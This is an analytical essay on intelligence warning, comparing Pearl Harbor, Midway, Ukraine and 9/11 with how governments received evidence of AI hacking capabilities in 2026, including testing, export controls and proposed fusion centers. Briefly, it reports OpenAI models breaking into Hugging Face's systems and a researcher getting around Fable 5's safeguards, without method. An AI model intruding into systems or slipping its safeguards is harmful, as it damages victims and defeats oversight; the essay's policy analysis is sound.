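### Pearl Harbor and Midway

Erik Dahl argues that preventing an attack takes both specific intelligence and a receptive decision maker. He says receptivity depends on whether the decision maker already takes that kind of threat seriously and trusts the people who report it.

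Pearl Harbor and Midway are easy to compare because the same officer, Edward Layton, ran intelligence for the Pacific Fleet before both. In December 1941 Layton could not tell Admiral Husband Kimmel where the Japanese carriers were and, as Copple recounts, assumed they were still in home waters. In late May 1942 Layton told Kimmel's successor, Chester Nimitz, that a Japanese force would approach Midway from the north-west on the morning of 4 June and that American aircraft would first sight it about 175 miles away, a prediction that proved nearly exact.

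Decoded Japanese messages referred to the target only as "AF". To confirm that AF was Midway, the codebreakers had the base there falsely report by uncoded radio that its fresh-water plant had failed, and soon afterwards they read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Some officials in Washington still suspected a deception or expected an attack elsewhere. Nimitz recalled carriers from the South Pacific anyway, and had the damaged *Yorktown* back at sea after about three days of repairs.

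Dahl's two conditions, specific intelligence and receptive leaders, are hard to separate. The message about water was specific intelligence, but it also gave Nimitz a reason to trust the codebreakers. Japan had already attacked his fleet once, so nobody needed to persuade him that it might do so again. The theory also becomes circular if historians call leaders receptive because they acted, since receptivity then cannot explain why they acted. To avoid this, someone would have to record beforehand how seriously a leader takes the threat and how much the leader trusts the source. That would be fairly easy for AI, because an official could write down before each test which result would justify spending money.

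### From noticing to acting

*Warning about War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, treats warnings of armed conflict as attempts at persuasion. It examines who gives a warning, what it contains, how it reaches the recipient and what the recipient already believes. A warner the recipient knows and trusts has an advantage over a stranger with better evidence, and a warning is easier to accept if it includes an action the recipient can take. A recipient may notice a warning without believing it, believe it without ranking it above other problems, or rank it highly and still find no useful response.

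Suppose that a warning has an 80% chance of passing each of these four stages: notice, belief, priority and response. It then leads to action only 41% of the time, even though nobody at any stage is especially careless. (The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the stages are independent.)

In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) objects to calling a whole warning process a success or a failure, and instead grades three parts separately: the quality of the analysis, its communication to decision makers, and their receptivity. Each part receives one of five grades, from full success through near success, a moderate mixture and significant failure to complete failure. Separate grades make it easier to choose the right remedy. For example, reorganising the analysts will not help if they judged a threat correctly and reported it promptly but leaders ignored them.

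The three can also conflict. Ikani notes that analysts who want to be quick and clear may leave themselves less time to assess the threat, and those who want to persuade may oversimplify. But a slow warning can leave too little time to prepare. The last messages about a Japanese attack reached Hawaii on the morning of 7 December, when it was probably too late for the fleet to do much with them.

Under this scheme, leaders who reject a warning have not failed if they received it in time, understood it and dismissed it on its merits. That seems fair, since otherwise every decision to accept a risk would count as a mistake. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a minister weighed a warning and found it weak or did not want to hear it.

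### Warnings that clash with policy

Leaders may not want to hear a warning that would upset a policy they are committed to. Copple reports that Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett argue that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They say presidents and defence officials largely failed to recognise these warnings because they were pursuing other, sometimes contradictory, policies.

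Three US presidents had such policies. Before the Korean War, Harry Truman's government had cut military spending and publicly left South Korea outside the line in the Pacific that it promised to defend. In late 1967, shortly before the Tet Offensive, Lyndon Johnson's government was telling Americans that the Vietnam War was going well. In 1979, Jimmy Carter wanted the Senate to approve an arms treaty with Moscow.

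This is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments have so many policies that almost any warning will conflict with one of them. "Unambiguous" also looks too strong for Korea. In an estimate dated 19 June 1950, six days before the invasion, the CIA judged that North Korea was able to capture Seoul. It did not predict that North Korea was about to try, so a president who fully accepted the estimate could still have been surprised.

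Copple instead concludes from past surprises that the error is waiting for an unambiguous warning. Copple once watched American military planners try to agree on what such a warning would look like. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they started.

The commanders in Hawaii had several ambiguous warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The Navy had sent its "war warning" ten days earlier and knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, though it kept both facts from Army intelligence on the islands. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The duty officer assumed they were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them. Copple thinks the two senior commanders could have acted on what they had, but they waited for something clearer.

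Copple recommends plans that start from ambiguous warning and depend on how ready an enemy is to attack. Such plans may produce more false alarms, but they could help with the problem that Borer and colleagues describe, because leaders would agree on a response, and settle its conflict with their other policies, before a crisis.

Anyone who waits for unambiguous evidence about AI hacking might first get it from a disaster, though this is an inference from the military cases.

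### Ukraine in 2022

American intelligence on Russia's plans to invade Ukraine was about as specific as a government could hope for. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, report that the White House learned in October 2021 that a major attack was likely and that Russia thought it could take Kyiv in 72 hours. By December, officials believed that 70,000 troops were in place and that the number could rise to 175,000. British officials noticed that important units had stayed in Belarus after an autumn exercise, with large stocks of ammunition. The intelligence was weakest on the date. Officials thought an invasion likely on 20 January, and President Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February, eight days before it did.

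French military intelligence also had a clear picture of the build-up, but doubted that Russia would invade because conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and Russia had other options. France was right to expect heavy losses. By August 2023, American officials put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But France wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin would weigh such losses as a French general would. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland.

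Ukraine had the most to lose, but President Volodymyr Zelensky also doubted the warnings, partly because of errors of analysis. His circle thought Putin was bluffing, and Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region, where fighting had continued since 2014. They thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion, and when the invasion began, Russian forces there outnumbered Ukrainian forces twelve to one.

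Zelensky also had a practical reason for playing down the danger in public. Talk of war was frightening investors, at an estimated cost of more than $15 billion, and he feared that people would flee before the invasion and leave the country easier to conquer. The commander-in-chief wanted to mobilise faster but faced political obstacles. A hospital or bank that believes a warning about AI may face a milder version of Zelensky's problem, since visible emergency measures could alarm patients or depositors. Ukraine made some preparations quietly, and companies can do the same.

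The American and British governments tried to overcome doubt by publishing intelligence. Gustafson and colleagues call this "prebuttal" because it answers false claims before an opponent makes them. In January 2022 the United States accused Russia of recruiting Ukrainian officials to take over the government. Britain's defence ministry published a map of likely lines of attack, which proved correct. This did not deter Putin or persuade everyone else, and France accepted that the invasion was coming only the evening before. But the early warning gave Western governments time to send anti-tank weapons and prepare sanctions.

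Publishing intelligence helped restore the reputation that the American and British services had lost over Iraq, largely because the prediction came true. Gustafson and colleagues worry that officials have since released claims they had little confidence in, and that the services could lose the trust they gained.

The same services were badly wrong about how the war would go. American analysts thought Kyiv could easily fall, and a senior Ukrainian official recalls hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. The United States reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. After watching the Afghan government collapse in 2021, analysts may have been reluctant to expect determined resistance again. They could count Russian tanks, but training, morale and leadership are much harder to judge from outside. Some critics think Ukraine's allies would have sent more weapons, and sooner,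 if they had expected it to hold out.

Warnings about AI also combine estimates of the attacker's ability and the defenders' resistance. AISI's cyber ranges measure the first much better than the second. An agency could therefore judge a model's ability correctly but still misjudge what happens when criminals use it against a working security team. Overstating the danger might lead people to give up on defences that would have worked.

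### Who had to be persuaded in April 2026?

British organisations had general warnings well before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that keeping pace with frontier AI (the most capable models) would "almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience" for the next decade. By early April 2026, AISI and the NCSC had also published advice on using AI to strengthen systems, detect intrusions and automate responses to them. Mythos Preview made the threat more specific, because officials could now point to an existing model.

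Security agencies and financial regulators believed the news quickly, and regulators were meeting banks within days. In Tidy's BBC report, *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*, the head of the UK's NCSC, Richard Horne, argued that such tools could benefit security overall if people kept them secure. In *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, New Zealand's NCSC expected them to change the threat to organisations considerably. A commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, advised against treating Mythos as an isolated breakthrough. OpenAI had already introduced a model for security work, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and the Chinese company 360 had reported progress on its own system for finding flaws, so containing a single model would not stop the ability from spreading.

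The White House reacted less steadily. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain after the company refused to let his department use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bailey (2026) argues in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready* that a company can hardly give the government a clear picture of what is coming when the government has officially labelled it a danger. Meyer and colleagues would recognise the problem, because the government had formally decided to distrust the source with the best evidence.

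In the first week of May, a senior official suggested that new models might have to be proven safe before release, like drugs, and the White House chief of staff backed away from the idea the same evening. Meanwhile, federal agencies were reportedly seeking access to Mythos. By then the administration evidently believed the danger was real but had not agreed on what to do. In Ikani's scheme, failing to agree on a response can count as a complete political failure even if everyone understands the warning, though a month of confusion was probably a less serious failure.

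Bailey concludes that every such model will surprise the government until it has the people and systems to spot new abilities as they emerge. This may overstate how little the government could see. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it signed others with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft that same week. But what one office knows may not reach the people who write policy, just as the Navy's war warning did not reach Army intelligence in Hawaii.

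Among the organisations whose actions are on record, Mozilla responded fastest. According to Bailey, the Firefox team used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. The team had paid engineers, access to the model and the authority to change its own code. Few of the organisations that had to respond had all three.

| Who received the warning | What they could do | What they did in the first weeks | Likely limit (inferred) |
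|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Expand testing, help defenders get access | Floated and withdrew a vetting scheme; agreed tests with three more companies | No agreed response |
| Financial regulators | Question banks about their defences | Did so within days | Cannot fix banks' systems themselves |
| Software makers with access to Mythos | Find and fix flaws | Mozilla fixed a record number | Engineers' time |
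| Volunteer maintainers | Fix flaws that others report | No overall count | Unpaid time |
| Organisations that use the software | Install updates, disconnect old systems | No overall count | Staff, testing time, old equipment |

### Believing the warning without being able to act

Organisations that use software may fall behind even when they fully believe a warning. That spring, NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told them to expect a wave of security updates that would address decades of technical debt, the faults and shortcuts that software makers have put off fixing. It had arrived by November. According to Horne's figures, reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely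 used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

Suppose an organisation can test and install 40 updates a month and used to receive 35. If 60 now arrive each month, its backlog grows by 20 a month. After six months, 120 updates are waiting, and a new one at the end of the queue will wait three months. Giving the board a more alarming warning will shorten the queue only if the board pays for more staff or lets them install updates with less testing.

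The organisation can still choose which updates to install first. If only 15 of the 60 affect machines that attackers can reach from the internet, it can install those at once and let the others wait. It can also reduce that number by disconnecting machines that do not need to be online. These numbers are invented. Counts of flaws also exaggerate the work for users, because a single update can contain hundreds of fixes, but maintainers still have to examine every reported flaw separately.

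Attackers have fewer people to satisfy. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, describes an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet put AI to work as freely as attackers can. Chismon borrows a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that all problems of attack are technical. If an attacker's AI agent crashes a server, the attacker tries another target. If a hospital's agent crashes one while repairing it, patients may suffer, so somebody must approve the repair first. (The hospital is an illustration and not Chismon's own example.)

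Operators of power, water and transport systems are even slower, because some of their equipment is too old to repair and expensive to replace. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. Politicians were also worried by then. *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey in which members of Parliament warned that the country was unprepared, shortly after a House of Lords committee criticised the government's preparations.

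For much of 2026, opponents of the spending could reasonably argue that the evidence of more attacks was weak. In late September, and again on 3 November, Martin reported that software makers were issuing far more fixes but that experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later the NCSC announced a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Both statements can be true, because attackers may have switched to AI without attacking much more often overall, and investigators need time to work out how an intrusion happened. But a board that waited for confirmation got it about two months after the rise began. By then, as Martin records, organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, and cheap open models had lowered the attackers' costs.

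An organisation might leave its systems unpatched because it doubts the warning or because it has no spare staff. In the first case it needs better evidence, and in the second it needs money or fewer systems. Nobody has published a count of how many organisations are in each position, so it is hard to say how much of the slow response came from disbelief.

### Rehearsing the decision

Practising for a crisis can make leaders more receptive to warnings. RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president. The participants face an acute national crisis caused by a development in advanced AI and must recommend how the government should respond. One scenario is called "Cyber Surprise". Girven, who writes about the project for RAND, describes preparedness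 as a discipline that must be practised before the event, and hopes the exercises will bring some structured feedback to a field that is still mostly speculation.

European officials have done something similar. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a simulated AI crisis. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, and drew on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

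An exercise could reveal in an afternoon that two ministries each expect the other to warn hospitals, or that nobody present has the power to order a network taken offline. It could also expose disagreements like the one that stalled the White House in May, and leave time to settle them.

Copple notes that American war games before 1941 had begun with Japanese carrier aircraft attacking Pearl Harbor. In December 1940 the commander of naval forces in Hawaii also warned his superiors that Japan's first attack would probably be an air strike there. The attack still surprised American officers a year later. A rehearsal probably helps only if someone leaves it with a task to finish, such as listing the systems to disconnect or getting the authority to disconnect them.

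### The NCSC's response in December

The NCSC published its call for a response on 1 December 2026, the day AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy range. Peter Haigh wrote in his post that the unrelenting progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

The warning reached the public fairly quickly. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release. The announcement came 18 days after the last test and about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. That delay would have been serious if criminals could have used the model with its safeguards off, as AISI did, but ordinary customers could not.

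The post is more specific than *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the June statement from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, which gave a timeline of "months". KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC considers it likely that comparable hacking ability will reach open models during 2027. If the NCSC means "likely" as it does in its formal assessments (55 to 75%), the forecast has both a probability and a date, and readers can check it at the end of 2027.

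The NCSC is vaguer about the current danger. It thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic security standards, but it does not say what proportion. It adds that such attacks would probably be detectable, and that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. These qualifications are accurate, but a reluctant board could quote them as a reason to wait.

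The advice deals with this better than the forecast does, because most of it makes sense whatever the probability. KBY Technologies lists the NCSC's priorities:

- Remove internet access from everything that does not need it, and patch what remains within hours instead of days.
- Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that attackers may already be inside them.
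- Strengthen the rest of the network with better login checks, tested backups and rehearsed plans for an incident.

An organisation that takes weeks to install an update cannot quickly cut that to hours, however seriously it takes the warning. Disconnecting machines from the internet is more manageable and leaves fewer to patch. The NCSC acknowledges that none of the advice is new.

Two other parts of the post could make leaders more receptive. The NCSC tells them that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, which gives them a reason to reopen an old decision without admitting that it was wrong. It also suggests asking whether the organisation knows which of its systems are exposed to the internet, maintains them fast enough, would notice an intrusion, and could isolate and restore them. Dahl observes that policymakers prefer facts to analysis. An answer such as "we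 do not know what is exposed" is a fact about the leaders' own organisation, and they can understand it without expertise in AI.

Nobody can yet tell whether the post has worked. Asking boards whether they have read it would measure only notice, the first of the four stages. A better measure would be the number of outdated British systems still reachable from the internet, which the NCSC could count with a monthly scan.

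## Which institutions would shorten the path from test result to action?

A leader who is ready to act still has to receive the evidence. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, several American agencies held pieces of evidence about the plot but never put them together.

### The Phoenix memo

Jen Easterly, who led the US cyber defence agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, recalls the warning signs of summer 2001 in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). One was a memo from an FBI agent in Phoenix, who reported that an "inordinate number" of people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools in Arizona and suggested that the FBI check schools across the country. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, no manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks, and the New York office did nothing with its copy. In August, agents in Minneapolis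 who didn't know about the memo arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who had been learning to fly a jumbo jet.

By March 2000 the CIA knew that one suspected al-Qaeda member had a US visa and that a companion had flown to Los Angeles, but it put neither of these future 9/11 hijackers on a watchlist until late August 2001. When an FBI agent in New York asked to join the search for one of them, an analyst refused, believing that the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases forbade it. The 9/11 Commission found that everyone involved had misunderstood those rules. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame both legal and cultural barriers for the failure to share information, and in this case the misunderstanding did more harm than the rules themselves.

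The memo was less decisive than it looks in hindsight. The Commission thought that acting on it might have made the FBI take Moussaoui more seriously, but did not think that doing so would have uncovered the plot.

### What the reforms achieved

Congress relaxed the legal barriers within weeks. In December 2004 it created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies and gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies analyze pooled reports. States and cities set up "fusion centers" to share information with the federal government.

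The United States has not had another attack on the scale of 2001, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because such attacks were already rare and airlines also locked their cockpit doors. The direct evidence is mixed. In November 2009 the father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab told the American embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had joined extremists in Yemen. The government also had intelligence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing an attack and working with a Nigerian. The new center's analysts could see both reports but didn't connect them, and on Christmas Day Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb, which failed to explode properly. A White House review found that nobody had been responsible for following up the most serious leads.

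In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined 13 months of reports from the fusion centers and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. The Department of Homeland Security called the investigation flawed and out of date.

Both episodes suggest that sharing reports removes only one cause of failure. Someone must also be responsible for deciding what a shared report means and have the power to act on it.

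### Who holds the evidence about AI hacking

The evidence about AI hacking is scattered too. The table is an inference from how these organisations work.

| Holder | What it tends to learn first | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Scores during training, incidents in their own tests, customers' attempts at misuse | Secret intelligence about attackers |
| Government testers | How different companies' models compare with safeguards off | Early checkpoints, and models that stay inside companies |
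| Intelligence agencies | Foreign AI programmes and attackers' plans | Detailed knowledge of what each model can do |
| Software makers and network defenders | Which systems are exposed, and how long repairs take | Notice of the next model |

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes a missing exchange of information between companies and the government. Companies need the government's intelligence about real attackers to design good safeguards, and intelligence agencies need the companies' reports of suspicious use. Hersman formerly directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction.

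In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Covino point out that agreements letting governments test models before release may miss the models that companies use only internally.

Sometimes the victim knows first, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026.

An important difference from 2001 is that much of the evidence about AI belongs to competing private companies. A president could order the FBI and the CIA, both government agencies, to share what they knew, but reorganising the government cannot by itself bring the companies' evidence together.

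### Britain and the United States

No British law obliges a company to show AISI a model. AISI is part of the science ministry, while the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so test results have to pass between departments. The two bodies have made this fairly easy. The NCSC had helped to review Zero Energy, so some of its staff understood the test before any model beat it, and the two organisations published on the same day. But neither can make a company delay releasing a model or a hospital install an update.

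In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements that, according to NIST, its parent agency, cover assessment both before and after release. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The Biden administration had a firmer scheme, described in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, for the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety test results. The Trump administration scrapped it in January 2025, about 15 months before Mythos Preview appeared.

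President Trump signed a partial replacement, the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. It states that the section on covered models does not authorise a licensing requirement.

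Thirty days is probably enough to measure a model's capabilities but not to prepare for them. Even OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm how capable Astra was. Releasing a model to government first, then to trusted partners and then to the public could give some defenders more time, depending on how long the trusted-partner stage lasts.

The order also divides the work among several agencies. The NSA sets the threshold, CISA protects civilian agencies, the Treasury runs the clearinghouse, and CAISI, which has tested the most models, takes part only through its parent agency. Each assignment has some logic, but together they recreate the kind of boundaries across which agencies failed to share information in 2001.

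### The export controls of June

A government can act quickly with a power it already has. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly sort its customers by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the decision to an Amazon researcher who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive reported to the government. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that models already on the market shared it. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* records two other explanations: that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the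 White House's permission, or that the ban continued the administration's existing quarrel with the company. If the cause is in dispute, other developers can't tell what would lead to another ban.

Some of the harm fell on defenders. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the directive covered cyber defenders in partner countries, some of whom had been using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. The Commerce Department restored access for a list of trusted organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later.

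Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the model should stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus was hardened. Buying time to repair systems is a sensible aim, but the ban also took a useful tool away from many of the people doing that work.

Export controls are also a poor fit for AI. Reddie explains that the model stays on American servers while people abroad use it, so it is unclear whether the law treats this use as an export. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which no American directive could have recalled, pose the opposite problem. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that controls then work only at certain chokepoints.

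### The accord and the EU's law

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models' abilities, including hacking, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

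The companies later agreed to dates. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum standards in place and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord has a more basic gap as a warning system, because an auditor who discovers a jump reports it to the company's own board, and none of the four layers passes the finding to the people who would have to defend against it.

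The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand access to a model and test it, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

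The Commission learns from the Act's threshold that a large model is coming, but not whether the model can hack. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Such a model was involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Arrangement | Who must tell whom? | How soon? | Power to act | Main cost |
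|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and the NCSC | Nobody; access is voluntary | Before release, for some models | Advice | Dependence on companies' goodwill |
| CAISI's agreements | Companies that have signed, on agreed terms | Before and after release | None of its own | The same |
| June 2026 order | Nobody; developers may offer access | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None over release | Delay, and secret rules |
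| Export controls | Nobody; the government acted on a tip | Access ended within a day | Can shut a model down | Defenders and allies lost access |
| White House accord | Auditors tell the company's board | No deadline for audits | The board can order repairs | Companies hire their own auditors |
| EU AI Act | Developers tell the Commission | Two weeks after meeting the threshold | Tests, restrictions, fines | Compliance work for developers |

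Britain has the best connection between the people who test and the people who advise. The EU has the clearest legal powers and the United States has acted fastest, but no government has all three strengths.

A bill in Congress would give the United States a firmer answer to the first two questions. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Commerce would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. The law would have changed little in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its concerns about Astra within a day. It would matter more with a company that preferred to say nothing. Its effect would depend heavily on whether the seven days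 began with the first odd score or with the company's final judgement, which could come weeks later.

### A weekly council, a fusion point and plans made in advance

Easterly proposes a council that would meet every week to bring the evidence together. Technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would review incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what to do now if it were true. After each meeting, the council would produce a secret assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in that evidence and the steps to take. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

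Easterly says none of this requires a new agency or a new law. CISA already ran a similar partnership with technology companies, but Easterly thinks it lacked a regular schedule and consequences. Having a single official is the most valuable part of the plan, because it addresses the failure of 2009, when the reports were shared but nobody had to act on them. Weekly meetings would cut the average wait for a discussion to three or four days, but they would help less because companies could still take weeks to confirm a result before bringing it.

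Rosen and Covino would instead make an existing office the "federal fusion point" for information about AI risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would collect secret intelligence, CAISI would contribute test results and companies' reports, and the office would pass usable warnings to CISA and other defenders. The government has since moved some way in this direction. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the White House task force on AI, which adopted its charter on 15 October. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, and has commissioned a report on risks that include cyber attacks (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It could design a fusion point, but a permanent body would have to serve as one.

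Hersman wants a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center and run jointly by government and companies. It would start with biological, chemical and nuclear threats, because channels for sharing information about hacking are already better developed. Few company employees would have clearance to see its secrets, and many AI researchers are not American citizens. Hersman therefore proposes writing each report so that the less secret part can be separated and shared. Hospitals and water companies would see only that part, so it matters more for hacking than the secret part.

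Rosen and Covino also want a list of indicators, each tied to a response that officials have agreed beforehand. An emergency council of outside experts, already vetted, would assemble when an incident reached a set level of severity. Agreeing in advance probably saves more time than testing faster. Suppose it takes five days to confirm a result, ten to get the company's permission to share it, 14 to agree on a response and three to reach defenders, or 32 days in all. If the permission and the response are already settled and each takes one day to activate, the total falls to ten days. (The figures are invented.)

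A plan made in advance can also go wrong. A faulty test, such as one with a misconfigured router, could trigger it by mistake, and the trigger itself can go out of date. "A model completes AISI's 32-step range" would have been a good trigger in March 2026 but was useless by the summer. Rosen and Covino mention stronger export controls as one possible response. After June, it seems safer to automate only the simple first steps, such as repeating the test and calling the NCSC or CISA, and to have a named person decide whether to shut down a model.

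### Objections

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the American framework is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the ban on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration had reportedly approved. No law gives the president this power, and an administration could use it to punish critics or favour friends. Four days before the ban, Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

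One reply is that oversight should be written into law rather than abandoned. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order created a useful framework but failed to make it mandatory. Easterly (2026), in the earlier article *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*, adds that a voluntary system is weakest when competition is fiercest, and that an executive order lasts only as long as the administration behind it. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do this, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

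A government's power to restrict AI models may harm warning more by being unpredictable than by being strong. A company that fears a sudden ban has a reason to keep a worrying result to itself. Hersman would therefore forbid officials to use shared information to punish the company that supplied it. American pilots have had a similar protection since 1976. They report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to penalise them. A government can hardly promise to ignore a report that a model is dangerous, but it could promise not to penalise the company for reporting, and it could publish the grounds on which it would restrict the model.

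The government has so far kept such grounds secret. It finished its framework for covered models by 1 August but did not publish it. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group ARI, asked for the framework's release so that Congress could see it while writing its own rules. In October, Conner still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent.) The uncertainty about sharing matters a great deal to Britain, because AISI's early warning depends mostly on American companies. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the framework evidently hasn't ended such sharing.

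Officials have good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, but they can still publish who decides, how many days the decision can take and what right of appeal exists. CSIS, a Washington think tank that supports the 30-day review, argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that openness would also make reviews more predictable for developers.

The companies being tested might also capture the testers. AISI and CAISI need companies' permission to test, the accord's auditors work for the companies they audit, and CSIS notes that almost all the technical experts are in the private sector. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid rating agencies to rate their products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many products that later collapsed. But excluding the companies would mean losing most of the evidence. Rosen and Covino suggest federal accreditation for auditors, which would let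 somebody other than the client judge their work. On a weekly council, company staff could present their evidence and leave before the officials decided what to do. A legal right to test, like the Commission's, would also let testers publish bad news without risking their access.

If a single office combines all the evidence, it could turn one mistaken belief into the whole government's view, much as happened in Israel in 1973. To reduce that risk, AISI, CAISI and the developer could all see the same results but each record a separate forecast. The official who receives the forecasts should see their spread as well as their average. Officials may still ignore a recorded dissent. The 2002 estimate on Iraq included the State Department's doubts about a revived nuclear programme, but those doubts had little effect.

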